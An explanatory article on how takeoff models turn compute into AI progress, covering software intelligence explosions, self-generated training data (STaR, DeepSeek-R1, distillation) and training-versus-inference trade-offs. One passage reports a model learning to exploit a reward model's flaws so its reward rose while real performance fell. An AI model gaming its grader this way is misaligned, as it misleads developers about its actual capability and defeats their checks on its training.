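# Turning inference compute into training data in models of AI takeoff

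## How do takeoff models turn computing power into AI progress?

A takeoff model is a set of equations that forecasts how fast AI capability grows as AI systems take over the work of AI research. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." Computer scientists were writing differential equations for this feedback loop by the mid-1980s, as Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most of the recent models use equations adapted from the economics of growth.

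The premise has since partly come true. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. They argue that automating the rest of the research could compress years of progress into months.

Takeoff models start from computing power, or compute, which is the arithmetic operations that chips carry out. One use of compute has no obvious place in the takeoff models' equations. AI companies run their models to write out long stretches of reasoning, keep the attempts that pass a check, and train the next model on them. We need to look at the equations to tell whether this use of compute creates its own feedback loop or is already covered by an existing input.

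### Effective compute

A language model is a long list of numbers called weights. Training compute (C) is the number of operations a developer uses to set those weights in the final training run. Inference compute is used to run the model afterwards, for customers or for the company's own engineers. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas before the final run, mostly in trial runs whose weights the developer doesn't release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and the other 90% on experiments.

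Training compute alone is a poor guide to capability, because methods improve. Software efficiency (S) is how much capability a unit of training compute buys, relative to some base year. Multiplying the two gives effective compute (A), which takeoff models use as their measure of capability:

A = S × C

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, and let S equal 1 for that year. A year later, the developer uses four times as many operations, and better methods make each operation contribute as much as three did before. C is now 4 × 10^26, S is 3, and A is 1.2 × 10^27. With the old methods, a model this good would have taken twelve times the original compute.

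Researchers don't observe S directly, but infer it from the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that S rises about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. That interval corresponds to a doubling time between about two months and a year. S includes better algorithms and anything else that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability, such as better training data, which Epoch AI credits with a large part of the measured gain.

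S and C are not fully separable, though the formula treats them as if they were. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at a scale of 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. So some of the apparent improvement in software comes from using the same software at a larger scale, and that part of the gain stops when C stops growing.

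### The law of software progress

What makes S rise? Most takeoff models answer with a version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for ideas in general:

growth rate of S = k × S^(−β) × research effort

The constant k only sets the units. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as S rises. Researchers make the easy improvements first, so at a higher S the same effort buys a smaller percentage gain. Each doubling of S halves the growth rate that a fixed effort can produce if β = 1, and cuts it by about 16% if β = 0.25. Cunningham and colleagues point to studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed an ever larger research effort. Forecasts depend heavily on β. It is one of the two parameters that most delay the automation of AI research in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation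 in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

Research teams working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. To account for this, modellers define research effort as the amount of labour raised to a power λ, usually no greater than one. As long as people do the research, the equation doesn't determine how fast effort grows. Leading AI developers have expanded their staff two- to threefold a year, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. S keeps growing at a steady rate if effort grows just fast enough to offset β.

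### When AI systems do the research

If AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, better software increases research effort. For example, if an improvement halves the compute needed to run a researcher-grade model, the same chips can run twice as many copies.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if an expert-level system takes about as much compute to run as today's systems do. They start with the tokens (word fragments) OpenAI can generate in a day, on the order of 10^13. They divide that by about 500,000, the number of tokens models produced on a benchmark of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day.

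A developer can also use better software to build a more capable model instead of running more copies. The modeller then has to convert capability into an equivalent number of researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that this conversion is proportional, and call the assumption potentially questionable. Ord argues that equations in which better software only increases the number of copies describe a "labour explosion", and that nobody has yet modelled an intelligence explosion proper.

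Setting that dispute aside, let research effort rise as A^μ, so that a one percent rise in effective compute brings a μ percent rise in effort. With chips fixed, C is constant and A moves only when S moves. Putting this into the research law gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^μ × S^(−β) = S^(μ−β)

Better software adds researchers (an effect whose strength is μ) but also leaves them harder problems (an effect whose strength is β). The growth rate rises as software (S) improves if μ is larger than β, which means the ratio r = μ/β, called the returns to research, is above 1. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

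The research organisation Forethought gives a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months and progress is slowing. If it takes four, they need two months again and the pace holds steady. If it takes three, they need six weeks and progress is speeding up. Forethought calls the slowing case a fizzle and the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating AI progress from software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

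In the equations, each doubling of S takes 2^(β−μ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes one month (30.4 days) and shows results for two values of r, each with a high and a low μ.

| Returns to research | μ | Days for doublings 1 to 5 | Days to a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 1 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | about 300 |
| r = 1.2 | 1 | 30, 27, 24, 21, 19 | about 120 |
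| r = 0.7 | 0.3 | 30, 33, 36, 40, 43 | about 180 |
| r = 1.2 | 0.3 | 30, 29, 28, 27, 26 | about 140 |

The top row is Forethought's example of a fizzle, and even there software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. The low value of μ comes from the median assumptions in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which set λ at 0.6 and multiply it by 0.5 to reflect how much of software progress comes from thinking as opposed to experiments. With β at 0.25, r is 1.2. The threshold determines whether progress eventually accelerates, but at this μ a fizzle and an explosion look much alike for the first several months, so an observer might wait a long time to tell which is happening.

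Taken literally, the equation has S reaching infinity on a fixed date for any constant r above 1, about nine months out in the second row and two and a half years out in the fourth. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this, and takes the date as a sign that the equation must stop holding before then. Forethought avoids the problem by lowering r with every doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the first fully automated research. Ord also objects that the equations feed each improvement back into the research process instantly. In practice each cycle takes time, since frontier training runs can last three months or more, and S cannot reach infinity unless that time shrinks towards zero.

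### How firmly is r above 1?

Estimates of r are not very certain. Chan and colleagues rely on an earlier study of three subfields of AI, with central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the 90% interval for one subfield runs from 0.38 to 2.7, and only one of the three intervals lies wholly above 1. The averages behind the calculation also include a λ of 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. That is hard to reconcile with the stepping-on-toes effect, and it suggests that λ and β cannot be reliably estimated separately from these data, which use counts of published authors as a proxy for research labour.

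Forethought reaches its figure of 1.2 by adjusting an estimate of 1.4 from image recognition. It doubles this to 2.8 because better training efficiency also yields more capable models, then raises it to 4 for improvements made after the main training phase. It then lowers the figure to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would lose the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware brings, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen by 2030. Each adjustment changes r by more than 0.2, the gap between the final estimate and the threshold.

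These estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues find that progress today would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores, raised research effort by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point raises it by 9%, based on the speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey. They think the reported speed-up is too high, so r, in the notation above, is at most about 0.6. They expect r to rise as models become more useful in research.

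### Where compute enters

Training compute is the simplest case. It is the C in A = S × C, so doubling it doubles effective compute even without new ideas.

Experiment compute contributes to research effort, which Forethought models as labour times experiment compute, each raised to a power, so a shortage of one slows research without stopping it. Whether this is right is an open empirical question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted two specifications to data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers. In the baseline, labour could readily substitute for compute. When they allowed for experiments that grow along with frontier models, the two became strong complements, meaning that more of one achieves little without more of the other. If the second result holds and the supply of experiment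 compute is fixed, μ falls towards zero as the number of AI researchers grows, and r drops below 1 whatever the value of β.

Inference compute also adds to research effort, because it runs the AI systems that do research. This contribution was probably small until coding agents arrived. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

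Generating training data fits none of these uses of compute neatly. The chips are running inference, but the model is solving exercises, and nobody is researching how to improve AI software. The data helps set the next model's weights, though the developer can generate much of it before that model's training run begins. Since S includes better data, the benefit counts as higher software efficiency, which only research effort can raise in the research law. A developer could therefore double the number of chips generating data, have no new ideas, and record the resulting better model as a research advance.

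## How is inference compute turned into training data?

Generation compute (G) is the inference compute a developer spends on producing and filtering data to train a later model. Much of that data consists of reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes while working out an answer. Producing traces is easy, but it is harder to train a better model on text the current model wrote when many of its answers are wrong.

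### Generate, filter, train

The developer starts with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths questions with known solutions or programming tasks that come with tests. The model attempts each problem several times. It draws each token at random from a range of likely ones, so the attempts differ, and one may succeed where another fails. The developer then checks the attempts with a verifier, which can be a test, a proof checker, a reward model (a model that grades answers) or a person. The developer discards the failures and duplicates, trains on the rest, and repeats the process with the new model, which may now solve problems that the old one always got wrong.

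A model can improve by training on its own output because a verifier adds information about which attempts worked. If a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in four, training on the successful attempts makes those solutions more likely, and the next model may succeed most of the time.

The amount of useful training data that inference compute produces depends heavily on the choice of problems. If each attempt has a chance p of passing, the chance of at least one pass in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1/4, four attempts produce a usable trace 68% of the time and sixteen attempts 99% of the time. With p = 1/100, sixteen attempts produce one only 15% of the time. Problems the model never solves use compute without producing any data, and those it always solves produce plenty of data from which it can learn little.

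### Expert iteration and STaR

Alternating between slow problem-solving and fast imitation predates reasoning models. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The expert was a search program that simulated 10,000 games before each move, and the apprentice was a neural network that learned to predict the expert's choice without any search. After training on 400,000 of the expert's moves, the network played about as well as the search program, winning 87 of 162 games against it.

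The researchers then used the network to steer the search towards promising moves. The steered search won 97% of games against the original search, while the original with twice as many simulations won only 56%. A stronger search produces better moves for the network to imitate, so the cycle can repeat. Most of the running time was spent creating the data, because the search was orders of magnitude slower than the network. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, which *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes in the same terms, used this cycle to reach superhuman play.

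Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) brought the loop to language models in *STaR*. They gave a model with 6 billion parameters ten worked examples and had it write out its reasoning on 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They kept the reasoning traces that ended in the right answer, trained on them, and repeated the process until performance levelled off. Each round, they trained the original model afresh on the newest dataset, so gains passed from one round to the next only through the data.

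This simple version has two weaknesses. The filter checks only the final answer, and with five options, a random guess passes one time in five regardless of the reasoning. The loop also stalls once the model has solved every problem it can, because failed problems add no training data. Zelikman and colleagues addressed the second weakness by showing the model the right answer to each problem it had failed and asking for reasoning that led there. They removed the hint before training. The final model scored 72.5%, compared with 60% for the same model trained to answer directly and 73% for a model thirty times larger.

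### What the developer keeps

Research on this kind of data has grown quickly and is scattered. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 150 studies and system reports. For a takeoff model, it helps to sort the methods by what remains after the computation finishes.

| Method | What writes the text | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on filtered traces | The model itself or an earlier version | The traces that pass |
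| Distillation | A larger model or a slower process | The teacher's traces, usually after filtering |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | The model in training | The change to the weights; most traces are lost |
| Generated pretraining text | Often a small, cheap model | Rewritten or new documents |

STaR is an example of fine-tuning on filtered traces. The filtered traces form a fixed dataset that the developer can store and reuse. A recent example, *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), does all the sampling before updating any weights, so training doesn't pause while a model generates text.

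Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another model or of a slower process. The Hex network learned from a slow process. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic held back a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and used it to write and grade training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which improved significantly while its running costs barely changed.

### Reinforcement learning and DeepSeek-R1

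In reinforcement learning, the developer updates the weights after each batch of attempts, and the updated model generates the next batch. The Chinese company DeepSeek described this process in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started with a model that had been through pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It then trained the model to reason without showing it any human-written solutions, and called the result R1-Zero.

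At each step the model wrote 16 traces for each of 32 questions, which makes 512 traces. Over 10,400 steps that comes to about 5.3 million. Simple rules rewarded correct answers and the required format. The training method then compared each trace with the others for the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 traces are correct. Each correct trace gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct trace has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the correct traces more likely and the wrong ones less likely, so failed attempts are useful, unlike in STaR. But if all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from the group.

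R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This worked because the rules gave reliable rewards. When DeepSeek used a reward model to judge helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, because the model had learned to exploit the reward model's flaws. DeepSeek also reports that its early attempts with smaller models did not meaningfully improve AIME scores. The loop needs a reliable verifier and a starting model that is already good enough to learn from its feedback.

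Developers usually discard the traces after the update. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) instead saved the traces that "teacher" models had produced during reinforcement learning on maths and programming, and used them to train smaller students. Students that simply imitated the correct traces did worse than students trained the usual way, on a fresh set written by the finished teacher. Many of the saved traces came from earlier, weaker versions of the teacher.

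More careful selection closed the gap. The students first imitated answers to problems that the teacher had always solved, then learned from pairs of right and wrong attempts at problems it had sometimes solved. On average they matched students trained in the usual way, and the researchers avoided generating about 76 million tokens. That saving is small by industrial standards, but it complicates the accounting of compute, because the same generation compute can produce both a weight update now and a dataset that trains another model later.

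DeepSeek built a training dataset from the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, the company first trained a model on a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, and sampled several responses per problem from the resulting model. It kept the correct responses and removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning traces, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. It then trained the original pretrained model on the combined dataset and finished with more reinforcement learning. The dataset held about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion used in pretraining.

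*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) follows the same sequence for a model designed for agents that act in the physical world. A version trained by reinforcement learning writes four traces per question, and another model screens them for coherence. The developers then train a fresh copy from the pretraining checkpoint on the traces that pass, because they consider reinforcement learning an expensive way to scale up reasoning.

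DeepSeek also compared distillation with direct reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy on the 800,000 examples and another with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The distilled copy scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 47% for the other. Distillation also did better on the other maths, science and programming tests that *DeepSeek-R1* reports.

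However, the comparison leaves out the compute used to make the teacher. DeepSeek reports using 147,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) for R1-Zero and R1 together. Creating the datasets took 5,000 of these, and training the two models took most of the rest. The student also scored below its teacher's 79.8%. The result is good evidence that distillation transfers an existing ability to another model with little compute, but much weaker evidence that it can improve the best models. DeepSeek concludes that further advances may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

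### Generated text for pretraining

Developers usually add reasoning traces after pretraining, but they also generate text for pretraining itself. The most common approach at large scale is to have a model rephrase existing web pages, keeping the facts but changing the wording and structure. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, NVIDIA's Eric Tramel (2026) traces the growth of these methods, starting with a 2023 model that Microsoft trained on about 7 billion tokens of generated textbooks. A year later, 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset were generated.

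No verifier checks these documents the way a test checks a program, so their value depends heavily on the source text. Tramel cites a study of more than 1,000 models in which those trained on a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given performance five to ten times faster. Purely generated text did no better than web text alone, so a developer couldn't get this gain by leaving out the web text and generating more.

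### A complete recipe from 2026

Current developers combine all these methods. *Olmo 3* (2025) provides data and intermediate models for every stage of an open model's development. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the best-documented recipe of 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA describes a larger model and releases its weights, training recipe and data.

NVIDIA pretrained the model on 20 trillion tokens, including rewritten web pages and generated questions with answers. In a test on a related model, adding generated questions based on the training portions of public datasets raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8% to 41.9%. The generated questions resemble the benchmark tasks in format, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with that format.

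Next, NVIDIA fine-tuned the model on traces from several teachers. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 generated 3.7 million maths solutions. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B generated traces for competitive programming, of which 3.5 million remained after filtering. For programs that run on its own chips, NVIDIA compiled each candidate, tested its numerical results and measured its speed, then kept the fastest correct version.

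For repairs to real software, NVIDIA excluded traces in which the model edited code without running any tests or repeatedly undid its own edits, even when the repair worked. Training on such traces can teach a model bad habits.

The fine-tuned model then went through reinforcement learning, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. Tiwari and colleagues calculate that it generated about 1.46 million traces over 178 steps. Meanwhile, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialised teacher models in areas such as agentic work. In the last main stage, the student model generated its own attempts and the teachers gave feedback on every token. This is distillation because the student learns from the teachers' feedback, but as in reinforcement learning, the student generates the text.

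Many of the teacher models in the fine-tuning stage came from other companies, so NVIDIA used its generation compute to give its own models abilities that others had already developed. A takeoff model that tracks the world's most capable systems should separate compute used to catch up from compute used to extend the frontier.

### The cost of a kept token

Let N be the number of active parameters, the weights used to process each token. In some designs this is a small part of the total. Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each active weight. Training on a token takes about 6N, because after the forward calculation the computer works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change. Tramel uses the same two figures to estimate the compute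 required for generated pretraining text.

If a fraction p of the traces passes the verifier, and all traces are about the same length, the model has to write 1/p tokens for each one the developer keeps:

operations per kept token = 2N/p + 6N

Take a model with N = 10^11 and a pass rate of p = 1/4. The developer wants one million traces of 10,000 tokens each, or 10^10 tokens in total.

- The model has to write 4 × 10^10 tokens at 2 × 10^11 operations each, which comes to 8 × 10^21.
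- Training once on the 10^10 kept tokens, at 6 × 10^11 operations each, takes 6 × 10^21.
- The total is 1.4 × 10^22 operations.

The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training took about 6 × 10^23 operations, some forty times as many.

Generation takes 1/(3p) times as much compute as training, where p is the fraction of traces that pass. That is a third as much when every trace passes, the same amount when one in three passes, and about 33 times as much when one in a hundred passes. On hard problems, where few traces pass, nearly all the compute therefore goes into generating attempts. A better model that passes more often would need less compute for each kept token, although the saving shrinks if the developer then moves on to harder problems.

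The formula changes slightly for the other methods. In distillation, the first N is the teacher's and the second is the student's. DeepSeek trained on its dataset two or three times, which raises the training term to between 12N and 18N. In reinforcement learning, the model usually trains on failures as well as successes, so each token takes 2N + 6N operations, a quarter of them for generation.

Rephrasing web pages takes little compute because the generator can be small. In one case that Tramel works through, a model with 8 billion parameters needed 180 billion tokens of ordinary web text to reach a certain accuracy. It needed only 23 billion tokens to reach the same accuracy when a model with 3 billion parameters had rephrased the text. Training compute fell from 8.6 × 10^21 operations to 1.1 × 10^21, and generating the text added 1.4 × 10^20.

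### What the formula omits

The 2N figure leaves out the extra compute needed for long contexts. Most language models process information about all the earlier tokens to write each new one, and this work grows with the length of the trace. It matters little for a short answer but can add substantially to the compute needed for a trace tens of thousands of tokens long.

The formula also assumes that verification takes no compute. Comparing two numbers takes almost none, but having a second model read each trace requires more inference, and running software tests also takes compute. DeepSeek used its earlier model, V3, to judge some answers that simple rules couldn't grade.

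The formula's largest omission is probably that generation uses chips less fully than training does. During training, a chip can process all the tokens of a text at once. During generation, the model has to finish each token before starting the next, so the chip spends much of its time fetching weights and stored results from memory. Tiwari and colleagues cite a measurement that generating traces took 87% of the energy used in the reasoning-specific training of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model. Under the formula, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations in reinforcement learning. If the developers trained on every attempt, each operation of generation used roughly twenty times as much energy as one of training.

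DeepSeek's figures support the same conclusion. Each of its chips can in theory do about 10^15 operations a second, so 5,000 GPU-hours could supply 1.8 × 10^22 operations. With 37 billion active parameters, the model needed only about 3 × 10^20 operations to generate the reasoning traces that DeepSeek kept, a sixtieth of that capacity. Failed attempts, judging and idle hardware must explain the rest. DeepSeek doesn't give a pass rate, but if one attempt in four passed and judging took little compute, the chips ran at about 7% of their peak speed.

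Generation can also take up a large share of a developer's hardware. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the Olmo 3 developers used about 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate synthetic data and 1.5 million for the final training runs. The chips differed, so the hours aren't directly comparable. The estimated carbon emissions were almost equal, at 675 and 647 tonnes. To estimate how much training or experimentation the same chips could have done, a modeller should measure generation in chip time, because a count of operations would greatly understate its use of hardware.

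## What do measured trade-offs between training and inference compute tell a modeller?

Chips that generate training data could instead train a larger model or answer customers' questions. To compare these uses, a modeller needs to know how much a given amount of compute achieves in each. Researchers have measured part of this. A model trained with less compute can often match one trained with more if it uses more compute on each answer, and several groups have estimated how much more it needs. They weren't trying to value generated data, but their estimates give a rough way to convert a saving in inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute.

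### The first estimates

Later work mostly starts from *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, a report for Epoch AI by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023). They examined how far a developer could use each of several techniques to cut training or inference compute by adding more of the other, while keeping performance constant. The table gives the largest span they found for each technique, in orders of magnitude (OOM).

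| Technique | How it works | Span in training | Span in inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Train a smaller model on more text | 1.2 OOM | 0.7 OOM |
| Pruning | Remove weights that matter little | about 1 OOM | about 1 OOM |
| Tree search | Simulate more continuations before each move in a game | 1.6 OOM | 1.6 OOM |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | Make many attempts and choose among them | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM |
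| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | Make many attempts and let an automatic test find a correct one | 3 OOM | 6 OOM |
| Chain of thought | Write out the reasoning before answering | no estimate | no estimate |

According to DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, a given amount of training compute yields the best performance when the model is trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Overtraining means going well past that ratio. The developer gets less performance for the training compute, but the model is smaller and needs fewer operations per token whenever it runs.

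As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. Because the exchange is slightly unfavourable in both directions, the curve of constant performance must bend, and any single exchange rate applies to only part of the curve. They thought that combining techniques could extend the trade-off to two or three orders of magnitude. Combining more than two techniques would add little, because many of them save compute in the same way. For example, overtraining and pruning both make the model smaller.

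In 2023, users could choose whether to ask for a chain of thought but couldn't adjust how much reasoning the model did, so there was no range of settings over which to measure a trade-off. Reasoning models have since made chain of thought the most important technique in the table.

The row for tasks whose answers are easy to check describes the set-up developers now use to generate training data. In this set-up, a model using a million times more inference compute could match one trained with a thousand times more compute. Villalobos and Atkinson didn't expect many economically important tasks to allow this, though one example they gave of a task that does was writing a program that passes automatic tests.

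### How to divide a compute budget

In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Ege Erdil works out how much compute a developer should spend on training and on inference if one can replace the other. Suppose a company spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference, and can trade an order of magnitude of one for an order of magnitude of the other. By increasing training compute tenfold and cutting inference compute tenfold, it gets the same performance for 10 + 10 = 20 units instead of 101.

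The general result takes only a few lines. Let T be training compute (the C in the formula for effective compute) and let I be all the inference compute that the model uses over its life. Suppose that the developer can give up β OOM of training by adding α OOM of inference. This β has nothing to do with the β in the law of software progress, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A step of size t along the curve of constant performance changes total compute to

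T × 10^(−βt) + I × 10^(αt)

If the developer is already at the cheapest split, a tiny step in either direction saves nothing, so the derivative at t = 0 must be zero. That gives αI = βT, and therefore

training's share of compute = T / (T + I) = α / (α + β)

With α = 2 and β = 1, for example, training should get two-thirds of the budget. Erdil checks this with a budget of 300 units. From an even split, raising training by 0.1 OOM and cutting inference by 0.2 OOM lowers the total to about 283. The same step from a split of 200 for training and 100 for inference raises the total to about 315.

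The best split between training and inference compute depends only on the ratio of α to β, and isn't very sensitive to it. One kind of compute should exceed the other by more than a factor of ten only if the ratio is above 10 or below 0.1. The trade-off also needs to hold only near the developer's actual choice, not over a wide range.

Erdil compared this with what was then known about OpenAI, which was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were training models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and each training token takes about three times as many operations as a generated one. Training a model therefore took about as much compute as a year of inference.

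That balance may not have lasted. Chan and colleagues put OpenAI's current capacity at about 10^13 tokens a day, a hundred times the older figure, while pretraining datasets still hold tens of trillions of tokens. If customers use most of that capacity, either inference now uses far more compute than training, or training includes a great deal of compute besides pretraining. Erdil thought the first possibility was the most plausible way for his conclusion to fail, since developers may have already used up the known ways to save inference compute.

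Generating training data is inference, but the developer uses that compute once, before serving any customers, so in this calculation it counts as training compute. A later Epoch AI essay treats it the same way, listing distillation among the techniques that raise training compute and lower inference compute. The allocation result then gives the total for one-off compute, but not how to divide that total between generating data and training on it.

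### Why doubling compute more than doubles output

The same essay turns the exchange rate into a production function, an equation for how much work a developer's AI systems can do. Write c for α/β, the number of OOM of inference that replace one OOM of training. The derivation needs two assumptions:

- Running twice as many copies of a model produces twice as much output, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I for some function g.
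- Output stays the same if training compute falls by a factor x and inference compute rises by a factor x^c, so f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c).

Setting x equal to T in the second assumption gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c). By the first assumption, this equals g(1) × I × T^c. Since g(1) is a constant,

output ∝ I × T^c

Doubling both kinds of compute therefore multiplies output by 2 × 2^c. With c = 1, output quadruples. One doubling comes from running twice as many copies, and the other from each copy making better use of its inference compute. A company of people can't do this, because it has to train every new employee separately, while a developer trains a model once and copies it. Under this function, the best split of a fixed budget gives training a share of c/(1 + c), which matches Erdil's result.

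Taken literally, the derivation shrinks the training run to a single operation and makes up for it with an enormous amount of inference, which is further than any real trade-off extends. Epoch AI shows that the conclusion still holds if the exchange works only while T/I stays between two fixed bounds, because a series of smaller exchanges gives the same result.

Even within those bounds, extra training compute must eventually stop reducing the inference compute that a given task needs. Otherwise, output would keep growing faster than the number of chips, and a large enough data centre would produce tokens using less than one operation each. The argument also holds prices constant, although a large increase in AI output would probably lower the price of whatever it produced.

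Epoch AI illustrates what the function could do to growth with an imaginary economy in which AI systems make computer chips. A fraction q of the chip stock K does training and the rest does inference, and all output goes into new chips:

dK/dt ∝ (1 − q) × K × T^c and dT/dt = q × K

Growth in this economy accelerates because each time the number of chips doubles, cumulative training compute also doubles, which multiplies the growth rate of K by 2^c.

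However, this loop depends on making more chips. If K is fixed, as in a software intelligence explosion, T rises by the same amount every year and output grows in proportion to T^c, so the percentage growth rate of output falls steadily towards zero. Increasing returns to compute are therefore not evidence for acceleration from software alone.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI automation affects the economy, uses the trade-off in another way. It assigns each task a level of training compute at which AI can do the task with the least inference compute. If the largest training run falls short of that level by some factor, the inference compute needed rises by that factor to the power m. With m = 1.4, a tenfold shortfall means the task needs about 25 times as much inference compute. If the multiplier exceeds a set maximum, the model treats the task as infeasible. Epoch AI lists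 the availability and quality of data among the model's omissions.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models made it possible to measure the technique that Villalobos and Atkinson couldn't. In 2025, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores within a family of models, then read off the compute corresponding to the reasoning model's score. Epoch AI had already used this kind of measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, where some improvements made after training raised performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would have.

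OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did as well on a set of graduate-level science questions as its predecessor GPT-4o would have done with about nine times as much pretraining. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the gain was equivalent to multiplying pretraining by 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones.

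Part of this gain comes from what the model learned, and the rest from thinking for longer on each question. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet helps to separate the two because it can answer with or without extended thinking. Ho and Berg found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so if the total gain is a factor of 10, each contributed roughly a factor of 3. The gain from training is the better guide to generated data, since it remains in the weights when the model answers quickly. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the "training" gain came from longer answers.

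Extended thinking increased the number of tokens another 10 to 20 times. By this estimate, 1 to 1.3 OOM of inference replaced about half an OOM of training, which makes c between 2 and 2.6. I wouldn't put much weight on this estimate, because it assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. It also attributes every other improvement between the two models to reasoning.

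About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks also tend to use questions with checkable answers, the kind that suits reasoning models best.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord gives an example in which reasoning training improved a model mostly by letting it make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. He also cites OpenAI's chart for o1, in which 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that slope, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

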